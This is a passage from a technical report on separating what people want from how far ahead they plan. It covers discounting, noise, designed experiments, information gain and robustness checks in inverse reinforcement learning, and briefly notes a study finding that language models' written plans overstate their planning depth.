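The result doesn't make the strict cutoff a workable explanation in the book's problem, where every day's work takes the same effort and the observer knows it. But few observers of real people know that the effort is constant. Procrastination also has other possible causes. Chebolu and Dayan, who built a taxonomy of its types, simulated exponential discounters, inconsistent discounters, and people who put off work while they waited for more interesting tasks. An observer who sees only the completion dates should keep a wide posterior over both how much people care and how they discount.

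### Giving in to temptation on the way

A route can reveal more than a completion date because it shows what someone was aiming for before she changed her mind. In an example from Evans and colleagues, an agent sets off along the shortest path to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop near the end, and goes in. Another branch of the same chain was closer to where she started, so if she had simply wanted a donut, she could have had one sooner.

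Evans and colleagues' model gives two main explanations when the agent knows the neighbourhood. Either her choices are very noisy, or she is a Naive hyperbolic discounter who preferred the café from a distance and the donut from close up. In the second case, the café must be worth more to her than the donut, but not so much more that she would have resisted the donut.

To illustrate how wide that range is, suppose the donut is worth 10. At the start, the donut shop is six steps away and the café is nine. At the turning, the shop is one step away and the café is four.

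| Discount rate k | She sets off for the café if it is worth more than | She gives in if the café is worth less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 13.8 | 20 |
| 1 | 14.3 | 25 |
| 2 | 14.6 | 30 |

Without discounting, no value the agent could place on the café explains her route. With a discount rate of k = 2, she might value the café almost three times as much as the donut she ate.

A Sophisticated agent foresees that she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop. If the café were worth little to her, she would go straight to a donut shop, and if it were worth a great deal relative to her discount rate k, she could walk past the donuts without giving in. The joint posterior is therefore highest where the café's utility and k are in balance, so the two are positively correlated.

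A strict cutoff explains neither route well. To set off for the café deliberately, the agent must have it within her horizon. The café stays within her horizon, with the same weight, as she gets closer, so passing the donut shop gives her no reason to change her mind. An agent whose horizon didn't reach the café would head toward it only by chance.

A cutoff makes people change their plans when something further away comes within their horizon. In the side-door example, the person walked past a reward of 5 because a reward of 8 had just entered her horizon. Hyperbolic discounting instead makes people abandon a distant reward for a near one, or put off something unpleasant when it is near.

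In an example from Skalse and Abate, a naive hyperbolic discounter joins a gym and then doesn't exercise, which no planning cutoff would produce with the same rewards. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16 at the next step, and the benefit of 30 comes one step later. With discount parameter k = 1, the discounter at home values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she joins. Once she has joined, she values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. Someone with a cutoff of two steps or less doesn't count the benefit and never joins, while someone with a cutoff of three counts it, joins, and exercises.

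Such reversals can also come from conflicting preferences rather than hyperbolic discounting. *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* models a person as two systems. The impulsive system values a donut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0, and the reflective system values the donut at −1 and the smoothie at 1. The reflective system decides, but overruling the impulsive one lowers its own utility by ψ for each unit of utility the impulsive system gives up. The person drinks the smoothie today only if ψ is at most 2.

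Both systems discount a snack tomorrow exponentially, but the impulsive one discounts it more steeply. With discount factors of 0.6 and 0.99, she chooses the smoothie if ψ is at most 3.3. If ψ is between 2 and 3.3, she eats a donut today and orders a smoothie for tomorrow, much as a hyperbolic discounter might. The two accounts could lead a helper to different conclusions about her utilities, because in the two-system account, part of her really does prefer the donut.

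Mistaken beliefs can also explain the routes. Evans and colleagues asked 71 people to write their own explanations, without telling them what the agent knew or liked. Some suggested that he ended up at the donut shop because he hadn't known about the closer branch, and some that he took the detour because he had been heading for a noodle shop and found it closed. Both the participants and the model rated false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation. The model did so because temptation explains the routes only if the utilities fall within a narrow range, and a false belief doesn't require this.

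Background information changed how people explained the same route. In a separate experiment, 120 participants had seen two earlier trips that suggested the agent preferred the café, and they knew that its beliefs were accurate. With this evidence against the main rival explanations, they gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

The last experiment used the three trips for which the model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. The agent visited the café on only one of these trips, taking the long detour to get there. The probability rises further if the observer initially considers heavy noise less likely. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% thought that the agent preferred the café.

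This is reasonable evidence that people don't just count visits, but 54% of 50 people is only 27, which is hardly different from an even split. The experiments test whether the model's inferences match people's. They can't show whether those inferences are correct, because the agent was a drawing on a map and had no real preferences to check them against.

### Missing good options

When someone repeatedly passes up an option that would have been better for her, researchers in inverse planning usually attribute it to noise. How well this explanation works depends on whether the observer already knows her utilities.

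Suppose the observer knows that the near reward is worth 5 to the agent and the distant one 8. A softmax planner who considers both takes the near one with probability 1/(1 + exp(3α)). This is 5% when α = 1 and approaches 50% as α falls to 0, but never exceeds it. If the agent takes the near reward nine times out of ten over a long period, noise can't explain it, and a short horizon is a good candidate.

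If he doesn't know R, full planning can explain the same record. The softmax formula then requires

α × (5 − R) = ln 9 = 2.2

so R could be 0.6 with α = 0.5, 2.8 with α = 1, or 3.9 with α = 2. In every case he concludes that she values the distant reward less than the near one. The noise parameter affects only how much less.

At least he knows here that the near reward is worth 5. Without any such fixed point, he can't determine the scale of the utilities at all. Suppose he multiplies every utility by ten and divides α by ten. Expected utilities are sums and averages of utilities, so they also grow tenfold, and α × EU stays the same for every action. The agent's predictions of her own future choices stay the same too. The trade-off curve is therefore

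α × scale of the utilities = constant

This holds exactly for every planning horizon. More data from the same person can't distinguish the explanations, even if it comes from new tasks, as long as her α stays the same. Heidhues and Strack likewise find that in their model, multiplying all the payoffs and the penalty by a positive number doesn't change the time-consistent agent's behaviour.

Changing the horizon C changes which rewards the agent adds up, and rescaling the rewards can't reproduce that, so the horizon isn't part of this exact trade-off. The difference shows when the size of the distant reward changes. A full planner with α = 0.28 takes a near reward of 5 over a distant 8 about 30% of the time, but over a distant 20 only 1.5% of the time. An agent whose cutoff falls short of the distant reward takes the near one just as often in both cases.

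If no reward or cost lies within C steps, a reward-myopic agent moves at random, just as an agent with α = 0 would. An observer who sees only this part of her behaviour can't tell whether a cutoff or noise explains it.

People also miss good options for reasons other than noise or a fixed cutoff. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that large losses can make people stop searching along a line of action. Someone who does this may generally look far ahead and still overlook a reward that comes after a large loss. Forgetting has a similar effect. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* infers working-memory capacity together with the planning horizon, using simulated agents that uncover the values of options but remember only the most recent few. Such an agent can pass up an option it has already found to be good because it has forgotten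 the option's value.

*Human irrationality (2021)* reports simulations in which treating a myopic person as merely noisy led to very poor inferences about her rewards. Inference was often much better when the observer assumed the right type of irrationality but the wrong parameter value. Even an observer who allowed for myopia but chose the wrong kind did significantly better than one who assumed noise. This suggests that including some form of short-sightedness matters more than choosing correctly between a cutoff and a discount factor, at least when the person really is short-sighted.

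### Which way the mistakes go

For each kind of behaviour, the table gives the rival explanations and the error an observer is likely to make by assuming full planning with noise. The last column gives the likely error if the observer attributes the behaviour to a short cutoff when the person planned further ahead.

| Behaviour | Explanations based on planning | Other explanations | Error from assuming full planning | Error from wrongly assuming a short cutoff |
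|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a near reward over a distant one | The reward lies beyond the cutoff, or she discounts steeply | She values the distant reward less | Undervalues the distant reward | Ignores evidence that she rejected the distant reward |
| Works just before the deadline | Hyperbolic discounting, or a cutoff if the reward comes on a fixed date | She was waiting for an easier day | Underestimates how much she cares until she works, then overestimates her noise | Mistakes patient waiting for a failure to look ahead |
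| Gives in to temptation on a route | Naive hyperbolic discounting | She has conflicting desires, or didn't know about a closer shop | Overvalues the tempting option | Treats a deliberate start towards the café as chance |
| Misses good options | Short horizon, or a search that stops at large losses | Noise, forgetting, or dislike of the option | Underestimates her liking for the option, or overestimates her noise | Assumes that she would like options she has considered and rejected |
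| Refuses to explore | Short horizon | She loves the familiar option or expects little of the new one | Overvalues the familiar option | Undervalues the familiar option |

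## Collecting observations that separate horizon from preference

The diner's friend would learn almost nothing by watching her order the usual dish for another month. He needs a situation in which a far-sighted diner and a short-sighted one with the same tastes would order differently. If they travel together, he could compare her orders at a hotel where they are staying for a fortnight with her orders at one where they are staying for a night. A far-sighted diner has much more reason to experiment during the longer stay, while someone who thinks only about tonight has the same reason during both. In general, the observer should change something that matters only to an agent who looks far enough ahead, and keep everything else the same, including the agent's tastes.

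More data from one task is no substitute for observing the agent in different environments. In a task with four states and three actions, even unlimited observation reveals only eight independent choice probabilities. By the formula in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, the agent's discount factor, rewards and beliefs about where each action leads comprise 57 parameters. Many different sets of rewards therefore fit the behaviour perfectly. Their predictions generally differ once the environment changes, which makes forecasting unreliable but lets an observer who can choose the environment tell some of them apart.

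Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, work out exactly when another observation adds no information about an agent's objective. Their agent replans at every step with a fixed horizon that the observer knows, its motion is linear, and its costs are quadratic. If the observer has seen the agent's exact actions at two points, then its action at any other point on the straight line through them adds nothing, so the observer can learn more about the objective only from points off that line.

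### Changing the length of the task

The easiest change is to tell the agent she has more or fewer turns. Suppose the agent who likes chocolate plays two new games, one with two turns and one with ten. Each has a new unknown option that she thinks has a 0.3 chance of being champagne. On her first turn, she takes the chocolate in the short game but tries the unknown option in the long one.

If she looked only one or two turns ahead, the two games would seem identical to her at the start. She must therefore look at least three turns ahead, however much she likes chocolate. Taking the chocolate in the short game means that it is worth more than 9.2 to her, the exploration threshold for two turns. Giving it up in the long game means that it is worth less than the threshold for her own horizon, which is at most 16.2. With the same priors as before, these possibilities remain:

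| Horizon C | Values of c that remain | Mean of c | Standard deviation of c | Posterior probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | none | | | 0 |
| 3 | 10, 11 | 10.5 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 10 to 12 | 11.0 | 0.8 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 10 to 14 | 12.0 | 1.4 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 10 to 16 | 13.0 | 2.0 | 0.41 |
| Unknown | 10 to 16 | 12.1 | 1.8 | |

After a single refusal in a ten-turn game, the standard deviation was 4.7. Two choices have reduced it to 1.8, although the observer still can't tell whether the player looks three turns ahead or ten. An observer who assumed full planning would now get a mean of 13.0, so that assumption causes much less error than it did before.

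The table omits the case C = 1 and c = 6, in which the agent is indifferent between the options and would make this pair of choices by chance a quarter of the time. Including this case gives a mean of 11.7 and a standard deviation of 2.2. If the agent repeated both choices, the probability of this case would fall from 6% to about 1%.

The two games are this informative only if she changes her behaviour between them, which has just a 9% chance under these priors. If she takes the chocolate in both, the mean is 15.1 and the standard deviation is 4.7, almost the same as from the long game alone.

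Comparing games of different lengths also separates the hopeful, short-sighted agent (C = 1, p = 0.6) from the pessimistic, far-sighted one (C = 10, p = 0.13). The two behaved identically over ten turns. In a two-turn game, the first agent's threshold is still 12, but the second's drops to 4.6. If chocolate is worth 8 to both, only the first will try the unknown option.

In a game with a single turn, there is nothing to look ahead to, so every agent's threshold is 20p whatever her horizon, where p is the probability she assigns to champagne. If the observer can tell her the odds and she believes him, he can measure how much she likes chocolate in one-turn games and use longer games only to find out how far ahead she looks.

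This assumes that C stays the same when the length changes, which is doubtful. *Shorter planning depth and higher response noise during sequential decision-making* reports that people's inferred planning depth rose with the number of steps in the task. Some rise is unavoidable, since nobody can plan three steps ahead in a two-step task, but people also seem to adjust their depth to the task. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) gave people 90 puzzles in which they had to collect gems on a grid without crossing the same point twice. Some puzzles could be solved by always heading for the nearest gem, while others required planning up to eight gems ahead. The researchers compared the opening moves of 65 participants with those of eight planners that differed only in depth. In each group of puzzles, the shallowest planner that could solve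 them matched people best.

The two-game comparison still works fairly well if the agent draws a new horizon from the prior for each game. The same two choices then give a mean of 10.6 and a standard deviation of 2.6. The observer can no longer rule out values from 6 to 9, because the agent may have been thinking only one turn ahead in the short game.

### Moving a distant reward

With a few more choices, the observer can look for the horizon directly. He needs two rewards of the same kind, such as one chocolate and ten chocolates, at opposite ends of a corridor where she can't turn back. The single chocolate is always one step away from her.

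1. Put the ten chocolates one step away too, and check that she takes them. Her horizon can't affect this choice, so it confirms that she wants more chocolate rather than less.
2. Move the ten chocolates to two steps away, then four, then eight, doubling the distance until she takes the single one.
3. Try halfway between the last distance at which she went for the ten and the first at which she didn't. Repeat until these distances are one step apart.
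4. At the first distance where she gave up, replace the ten chocolates with a much larger reward and see whether she changes her mind.

If she is a reward-myopic planner with C = 6, she goes for the ten chocolates at distances 1, 2 and 4, ignores them at 8, goes for them at 6 and ignores them at 7. The observer finds her horizon in six choices, and would need 14 to find a horizon of 100. If her choices are noisy, the observer has to offer each choice several times.

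The last step is there because giving up at some distance doesn't prove that she has a cutoff. She might discount the reward, or not think it worth the walk. To tell these apart, the observer can measure how large the far reward has to be at each distance before she prefers it. Ignoring the effort of walking, and with a near reward worth 5, the tipping points are:

| Planner | 2 steps away | 4 steps | 6 steps | 8 steps |
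|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full planning | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reward cutoff, C = 5 | 5 | 5 | no size is enough | no size is enough |
| Discount factor 0.8 | 6.3 | 9.8 | 15.3 | 23.8 |
| Hyperbolic discounting, k = 0.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 22.5 |

Each extra step multiplies the tipping point by the same factor for an exponential discounter and adds the same amount for a hyperbolic one. A horizon cutoff is easy to recognise, but between two and eight steps the two discounters' tipping points are so close that an observer would need a lot of data, or much longer distances, to tell them apart.

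Moving the distant reward also lets the observer distinguish between pairs of discount factor and reward value that lie on the same trade-off curve. In the previous section, the agent took the near reward 73% of the time, which fitted γ = 1 with R = 4, γ = 0.9 with R = 6.1, and γ = 0.8 with R = 9.8. If the observer moves the distant reward four steps further away, these pairs predict that the agent will take the near one 73%, 92% and 97% of the time, respectively.

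The search works best in a place she doesn't know, where she can't use her memory to fill in what lies beyond her horizon.

The timing of observations also matters. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) compares models of human players that look one and three moves ahead. The difference in fit between them largely disappears towards the end of a game, so an observer trying to infer planning depth should focus on the opening and middle.

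### Making the same route harder to find

The observer can also make the route harder to find without making it longer. Jacob and colleagues illustrate this with an agent in a maze that contains a blue star and an orange one. When both are easy to reach, the agent goes to the orange star. In a second maze, the best route to the orange star is just as long as in the first, but finding it takes more search, and the agent settles for the blue star.

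No set of preferences explains both choices if the agent plans perfectly, because the rewards and penalties are the same in both mazes. Noise doesn't explain the difference either, since a softmax agent's choices depend on a route's value, not on how hard the route is to find. A cutoff of C steps also can't explain it, because the number of steps is the same. The remaining explanation is a limit on search, such as the latent inference budget.

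The observer can use this to bracket the budget. Suppose the star is four steps away. In a passage with no side turnings, the agent examines only four positions to find it, but in a maze where every position leads to three new ones, a full search to that depth examines 120. An agent who finds the star in the passage but not in the maze probably has a budget between these numbers, and the observer can narrow the range by adding side turnings to the passage one at a time.

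The agent must know that the star is there and that a route to it exists. Otherwise she may avoid the maze because she thinks the way is blocked, and the observer will wrongly attribute her choice to a limit on search.

### Giving less time to think

Time pressure changes how much an agent can work out without changing what she wants, unless it makes her anxious enough to want something else. Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, used it to separate the two. They gave 30 people logic puzzles disguised as circular patterns, each with one correct answer out of eight. After 90 practice puzzles of ten seconds each, the participants did 285 more with 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds to answer, without knowing in advance how long they would have.

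In this report's notation, the fitted model is

P(y | x, t) ∝ P(y) × exp(α(t) × U(x, y))

where y is the answer, x the puzzle and t the time allowed. P(y) is how often the person gives each answer overall, a kind of habit. The model separates resources from utilities because α depends only on the time and U only on the puzzle. Five puzzles at three durations give 105 free choice probabilities, which the model has to reproduce with 37 numbers plus the habit. Because α and the scale of the utilities still trade off exactly, Ortega and Stocker fixed that scale by hand, along with the zero point.

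The model fitted well, with an average error of 0.035 bits, compared with 0.050 for an ordinary softmax, which leaves out habit. α rose steadily, roughly with the logarithm of the time allowed. With less time, people fell back on their usual answers.

The experiment is good evidence that time pressure can separate a resource parameter from everything else, but I would hesitate to call everything else preference. The inferred utilities were highest for the correct answer on the four puzzles people had practised, and comparatively flat on a fifth they hadn't. Presumably they wanted to solve the fifth puzzle just as much but didn't know how. The parameter α isn't a horizon either, since each puzzle takes only one choice.

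To find out whether time pressure shortens the horizon or just adds noise, the observer can mix two kinds of choice. One is between rewards of 5 and 3 that are both immediate. The other is between a near reward of 5 and a distant one of 8. The table gives the chance that the agent takes the larger reward:

| | 5 or 3, both immediate | Near 5 or distant 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of time, α = 1 | 88% | 95% |
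| Less time, if it halves α | 73% | 82% |
| Less time, if it leaves the distant reward beyond her horizon | 88% | 0.7% |

Noise makes her worse at both choices, but a shorter horizon affects only the second. Kim and colleagues propose using time pressure to test the planning depths they inferred on the road. They cite evidence from Keramati and colleagues that such pressure can make people plan less deeply.

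### Reading response times and written plans

Letting people take as long as they like and timing them would be much easier, and there is a decent theoretical reason to expect this to work. Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, treat depth as a trade-off in which deeper search makes plans more accurate but decisions slower, so a slow choice should suggest a long horizon.

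In practice, response times depend on too many things besides planning horizon. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) analysed over 12 million games. For each position, they used a chess engine to measure how much better the move found by searching 15 levels deep was than the move found by searching one level. Players spent longer where the extra search was worth more, and the pattern was clearer among stronger players. A player who can look far ahead may therefore still move quickly when more thinking wouldn't help.

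*Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) reports that, in fast online games, strong players also hesitate when the two best moves are almost equally good. A long pause may therefore indicate a small difference in utility. In the gem puzzles of Eluchans and colleagues, the time people spent viewing a puzzle did not vary significantly with the depth it required.

Response times can still be useful. An agent who hesitates for a long time before taking the near reward has probably noticed the distant one, because an agent who never saw it would have no reason to hesitate. But an observer who adds response times to the likelihood must model them as depending on both the utilities and the horizon.

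Some agents write down their plans, but those plans can also mislead. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 9,696 written reasoning traces from language models playing the board game four-in-a-row. They turned each trace into a tree of the moves the model considered, then asked which parts of the tree best predicted the move it made.

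For every model the researchers fitted, a rule that used only the positions one move ahead predicted moves better than a rule that used the whole tree. Where the two rules disagreed, only the one-move rule was right on 1,236 turns, and only the whole-tree rule was right on 512. The researchers also removed selected paragraphs from the models' reasoning and found that the moves depended mostly on the shallow parts. An observer who had taken the length of the written plans as C would therefore have overestimated it, though models newer than these, which date from 2025, may make better use of what they write. Removing the deep part of a plan to see whether the choice changes is a better test than reading the plan.

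### Comparing people who share a goal

Sometimes the observer can't change the task but can watch several people do it. If they want the same thing but look different distances ahead, the differences in their behavior can help separate horizon from preference, as an experiment would. Yao and colleagues study this case with discount factors. In one of their examples, some intensive care doctors take patients off a ventilator sooner than others. Yao and colleagues interpret earlier removal as a sign of a smaller discount factor.

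This example shows what can go wrong when an observer guesses people's discount factors. Two people choose between a near reward worth 5 and a distant reward worth R that arrives four steps later. If the observer knows how noisy their choices are, he can estimate γ⁴R for each person, where γ is that person's discount factor, from how often they take the near reward. Suppose R is 8 and the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.8. The observer then estimates γ⁴R to be about 5.2 for the first person and 3.3 for the second.

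If he assumes factors of 0.95 and 0.8, the first person's choices imply R = 6.4 and the second person's imply R = 8, so no shared reward fits. If he assumes 0.99 and 0.88, both imply R = 5.5, because these guesses happen to have the same ratio as the true factors. He then has a unique answer that fits perfectly but is wrong.

Yao and colleagues prove the general version for agents with softmax-like noise. The observer must solve linear equations whose unknowns are the reward in each state and, for each agent, the value of each state. With the wrong discount factors, the equations may have no solution, or a single solution (up to a constant) that isn't the true reward. Each additional agent adds one unknown per state, but one equation for every action in every state. Adding agents therefore makes the equations harder to satisfy with wrong discount factors, although some of the equations may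 be redundant.

Their experiments support this. In their two-person test, any pair of discount factors could fit. With three people, they searched all combinations in steps of 0.01 in three small problems, and only the true factors fit.

They offer two algorithms, both of which try sets of discount factors and solve for the best reward given each set. The first, for agents without noise, looks for the reward that makes each agent's choices better than the alternatives by the widest margin, counting only situations in which the agents' behaviour differs. Without that restriction, the method gave two of three agents the same discount factor. The second, for noisy agents, looks for a reward under which simulated agents visit the same states as the real ones. The usual shortcut of maximising the likelihood isn't safe here, because their version of it can settle on a solution that doesn't reproduce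 the behaviour when the discount factors are unknown.

The learned rewards mostly worked well in altered versions of the tasks. Planning with them lost 4% or less of the achievable value on average, except that the algorithm for noisy agents lost 21% in the simplest problem. The discount factors were less accurate. In that problem, the same algorithm returned 0.53, 0.82 and 0.98 for true factors of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95. The order is right, but by the 1/(1 − γ) rule, an agent that looks 20 steps ahead appears to look 50. The algorithm accepts approximate matches, so it can return factors that an exact calculation would reject.

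*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites this work as showing that different planning horizons identify both rewards and discount factors. That claim seems too strong, since the evidence comes from three small artificial problems in which the observer knew everyone's choice probabilities exactly.

The bigger worry is the assumption that everyone has the same reward. Suppose two people both plan to the end, but the distant reward is worth 8 to one and 5 to the other. An observer who assumes it is worth 8 to both will infer a discount factor of 0.89 for the second person and see nothing wrong. Similarly, a doctor who takes patients off ventilators early may worry more about the harm ventilators do, rather than have a different planning horizon.

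The observer can check this by offering both people the same rewards with no difference in delay. A person who only discounts will prefer the 8 to the 5, while a person to whom both are worth 5 will be indifferent. With three or more people, the data also provide a partial check. If no set of discount factors comes close to fitting everyone, either they don't share a reward or the planner is wrong.

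### Choosing the next observation

An observer with several possible tasks can calculate which one he should expect to learn most from. The usual measure is expected information gain:

EIG(x) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | y)]

Here x is the task, y is what the agent does in it, and θ is the hypothesis about her. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits; a fair coin toss has one bit. For each task, the observer computes the posterior that would follow from each possible outcome and averages the remaining uncertainty. The best tasks are those in which each hypothesis assigns high probability to one choice, but that choice differs between hypotheses.

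Suppose he has seen the agent take the chocolate in the two-turn game and nothing else. He could repeat that game, offer ten turns, or offer a single turn in which he tells her that the chance of champagne is 0.72. The expected gains, in bits, are:

| Next game | Chance that she tries the unknown option | About c | About C | About both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two turns again | 1% | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
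| Ten turns | 15% | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| One turn, 0.72 chance of champagne | 52% | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The last column can be larger than the sum of the other two, because a choice can rule out combinations of c and C without narrowing down either one much. The ten-turn game mostly rules out combinations in this way.

The choice of game depends on what the observer wants to know. A friend buying her a present should offer the single-turn game, because what he learns from it is almost entirely about her taste. If he wants to know whether a reminder to think ahead would help her, he should offer the ten-turn game. When the tasks differ in cost, he can divide each task's gain by its cost.

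Anything larger than this takes a lot of computation, because the observer has to solve the planning problem for every hypothesis in every candidate task. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* applies the same idea to choosing environments for inferring planning limits.

The formula also assumes that the observer's list includes the right hypotheses. *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* fits people's choices with four planning strategies, which differ in whether they ignore unlikely outcomes and whether they discount them. Each strategy yields its own estimate of how many steps people plan ahead. An observer who considers only one strategy may choose tasks that measure its depth precisely and never discover that people were using another. He can guard against this by including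 several strategies among the hypotheses, so that tasks on which their predictions differ also score well.

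## Testing the fitted model and reporting what it shows

A joint posterior divides probability only among the hypotheses the observer listed. If none of them is right, the calculation still returns utility estimates, and these can look precise. Four checks catch most such errors. They are ordered from least to most demanding, and an observer whose model fails one should fix the problem before moving to the next.

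### Recovering known horizons and utilities

The observer first simulates agents whose horizons and utilities he has chosen. He runs his inference on their actions and compares the inferred values with the ones he chose. This catches programming mistakes and shows, before he collects any data, which quantities his observations won't determine.

Suppose a researcher simulates two players of the ten-turn chocolate game. One looks one turn ahead and values chocolate at 8, and the other looks ten turns ahead and values it at 18. Both refuse the unknown option every time, so the program returns the same posterior for both, with a mean of about 15. The program is working properly, but the researcher needs a different game to distinguish the players. The researcher can also simulate many agents drawn from the model's prior and count how often the 90% interval contains the true utility. If the proportion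 is much lower than 90%, something is wrong with the calculation.

The test should repeat the whole fitting procedure, not just its last stage. Kim and colleagues simulated road-crossers and measured how much each one's planning depth changed near a vehicle. Their method recovered the ranking on this measure with a correlation of 0.90, but they kept the planners fixed and refitted only the part that assigns depths. When they retrained everything from different random starting points, the rankings from different runs had an average correlation of about 0.5 on the crossing task and no more than 0.28 on the highway.

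Even a complete recovery test is easy to pass, because the simulated agents plan exactly as the model assumes.

### Predicting choices in a task of a different length

A model can fit the choices in one task perfectly and still be wrong about how they were made. To check for this, the observer fits the model to some choices and uses it to predict others, preferably from a task of a different length, where planners with different horizons are most likely to choose differently.

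After the player refuses the unknown option once in the ten-turn game, an observer who assumes full planning concludes that chocolate is worth 17, 18, 19 or 25 to her. In a new forty-turn game, a full planner should try the unknown option if chocolate is worth less than 18.9 to her. Two of the four values are below 18.9, so this observer gives even odds that she will try it. An observer who thinks she looks only one or two turns ahead predicts another refusal. A shorter game would not distinguish the two explanations, because she would refuse under both.

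Kim and colleagues held out 8 of their 40 road layouts and 4 of their 22 traffic scenarios, which tests the model in new surroundings but not at a new task length. Their results also show why the observer should score the probability a model assigned to the person's actual action, as well as how often its top prediction was correct. On the crossing task, the full-planning model's accuracy was only about ten percentage points below that of the model with varying depth, but its average penalty (the negative log of the probability) was 15.7, compared with 1.6. When the full-planning model was wrong, it had often assigned almost no probability to the person's actual action.

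Testing on held-out choices can also reveal overfitting. As Kim and colleagues fitted the depths for longer, predictions of held-out choices got worse, while the correlation between people's anxiety and the variability of their inferred depth strengthened from −0.13 to −0.34. At the setting they chose, the correlation was −0.30, but it was no longer significant once they controlled for how well people did the task. A correlation with a personality questionnaire is therefore poor evidence that a horizon model fits well.

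### Changing the priors

Next, the observer repeats the inference with other priors over the horizon and the utilities to identify conclusions that come from the priors rather than the data.

In the chocolate game, the observer began with 21 equally likely values for chocolate. The probability of a refusal is 14.5/21 for an agent who looks one turn ahead and 4/21 for one who looks ten turns ahead, so a refusal favours the short horizon by a factor of 3.6. This factor doesn't depend on the prior over the horizon, but it depends on the prior over utilities. If chocolate could be worth any whole number from 0 to 50, the probabilities become 44.5/51 and 34/51, and the factor drops to 1.3. A refusal is then only weak evidence of a short horizon, because an agent who looks ten turns ahead would also refuse if she liked chocolate enough.

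### Refitting with rival planners

The last check is to fit the same choices with different kinds of planner. If planners with a cutoff, a discount factor or a mistaken belief all lead to the same utilities, the observer doesn't need to know which is right. Otherwise, the observer can compare how well each predicts held-out choices, and should report all the inferred utilities if that doesn't settle it.

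The discount factor needs particular care. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that an observer who gets it even slightly wrong may infer a reward function that is almost unrelated to the true one. Suppose an agent can give up 900 now to receive 1,000 on the next step. With γ = 0.9, the trade is worth −900 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so the agent is indifferent. An observer who assumes γ = 0.91 values the trade at 10 and must infer a penalty of 10 to explain the agent's indifference. This false penalty is larger than either reward in the corridor example. Getting the noise parameter wrong doesn't cause this problem, because the inferred reward still ranks the agent's possible plans in the right order.

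The theorem describes the worst case, in which large gains and losses nearly cancel. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, likewise show that small errors in a model of behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they also find reasonable assumptions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. An observer can check which case applies by changing γ by 0.01, refitting the model, and seeing whether the inferred utilities jump.

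Changing the planner sometimes makes little difference to the inferred rewards. The rewards that Kim and colleagues inferred with varying depth had an average correlation of 0.75 with those from full planning on the crossing task, and 0.86 on the highway. Two runs of the same method agreed only slightly better on the crossing task (0.80 to 0.85) and about equally well on the highway. Both planners could still be wrong in the same way. In the simulations of *Human irrationality*, however, assuming the wrong type of planner harmed reward inference far more than any irrationality the observer knew about.

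### Planning errors that look like preferences

Some errors are hard to catch by refitting because they closely resemble preferences. One is a wrong estimate of what lies beyond the end of the search. Suppose someone in the corridor searches two steps ahead. The distant reward is worth 8 to her, but she guesses that everything to the right is worth only 4, so she goes right 27% of the time. An observer who assumes her guess is accurate will conclude that the distant reward is worth 4 to her.

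For a reward cutoff without discounting, the confusion is exact. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, and add Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the utility of every step from s to s′. Over the C steps that the agent considers, from state s₀ to state s_C, the additions cancel except at the two ends:

Σ [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] = Φ(s_C) − Φ(s₀)

Φ(s₀) is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect her choice. Φ(s_C) plays the same role as the estimate V̂ in the search planner. An agent with the altered utilities and no estimate therefore behaves exactly like one with the original utilities and the estimate V̂ = Φ.

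Standard reward-learning methods often include a term like this because it doesn't change the best plan for an agent who looks all the way ahead. Kim and colleagues left it out of their shared reward so that the value of whatever lay beyond each cutoff would go into a separate estimate. Their full-planning model kept the term, which accounted for about 40% of the variance in the learned reward signal on the crossing task. An observer can check for the problem by moving the distant reward to within two steps of the agent. If the reward is worth 8 to the agent, she will now take it 95% of the time instead of 27%.

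An observer can also infer a false preference if she plans further ahead when more is at stake. Suppose she looks three steps ahead for small rewards and six for large ones. With rewards of 5 and 8 in the corridor, she goes right only 0.7% of the time, but with 50 and 80 she nearly always goes right. An observer who assumes a single horizon must set it to at least six steps to explain the second result. To explain the first, he then has to conclude that the distant reward of 8 is worth nothing to her, and he will report that she cares only about large rewards.

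This also undermines the search for a cutoff in the previous section, where the observer offered a much larger distant reward and took a change of mind as a sign that she might be discounting. He can distinguish discounting from a horizon that grows with the stakes by multiplying both rewards by ten. An exponential discounter who preferred the 5 will still prefer the 50, because both values grow by the same factor. Someone who looks further ahead when more is at stake will switch to the 80.

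### Forgetting and inattention as rival explanations

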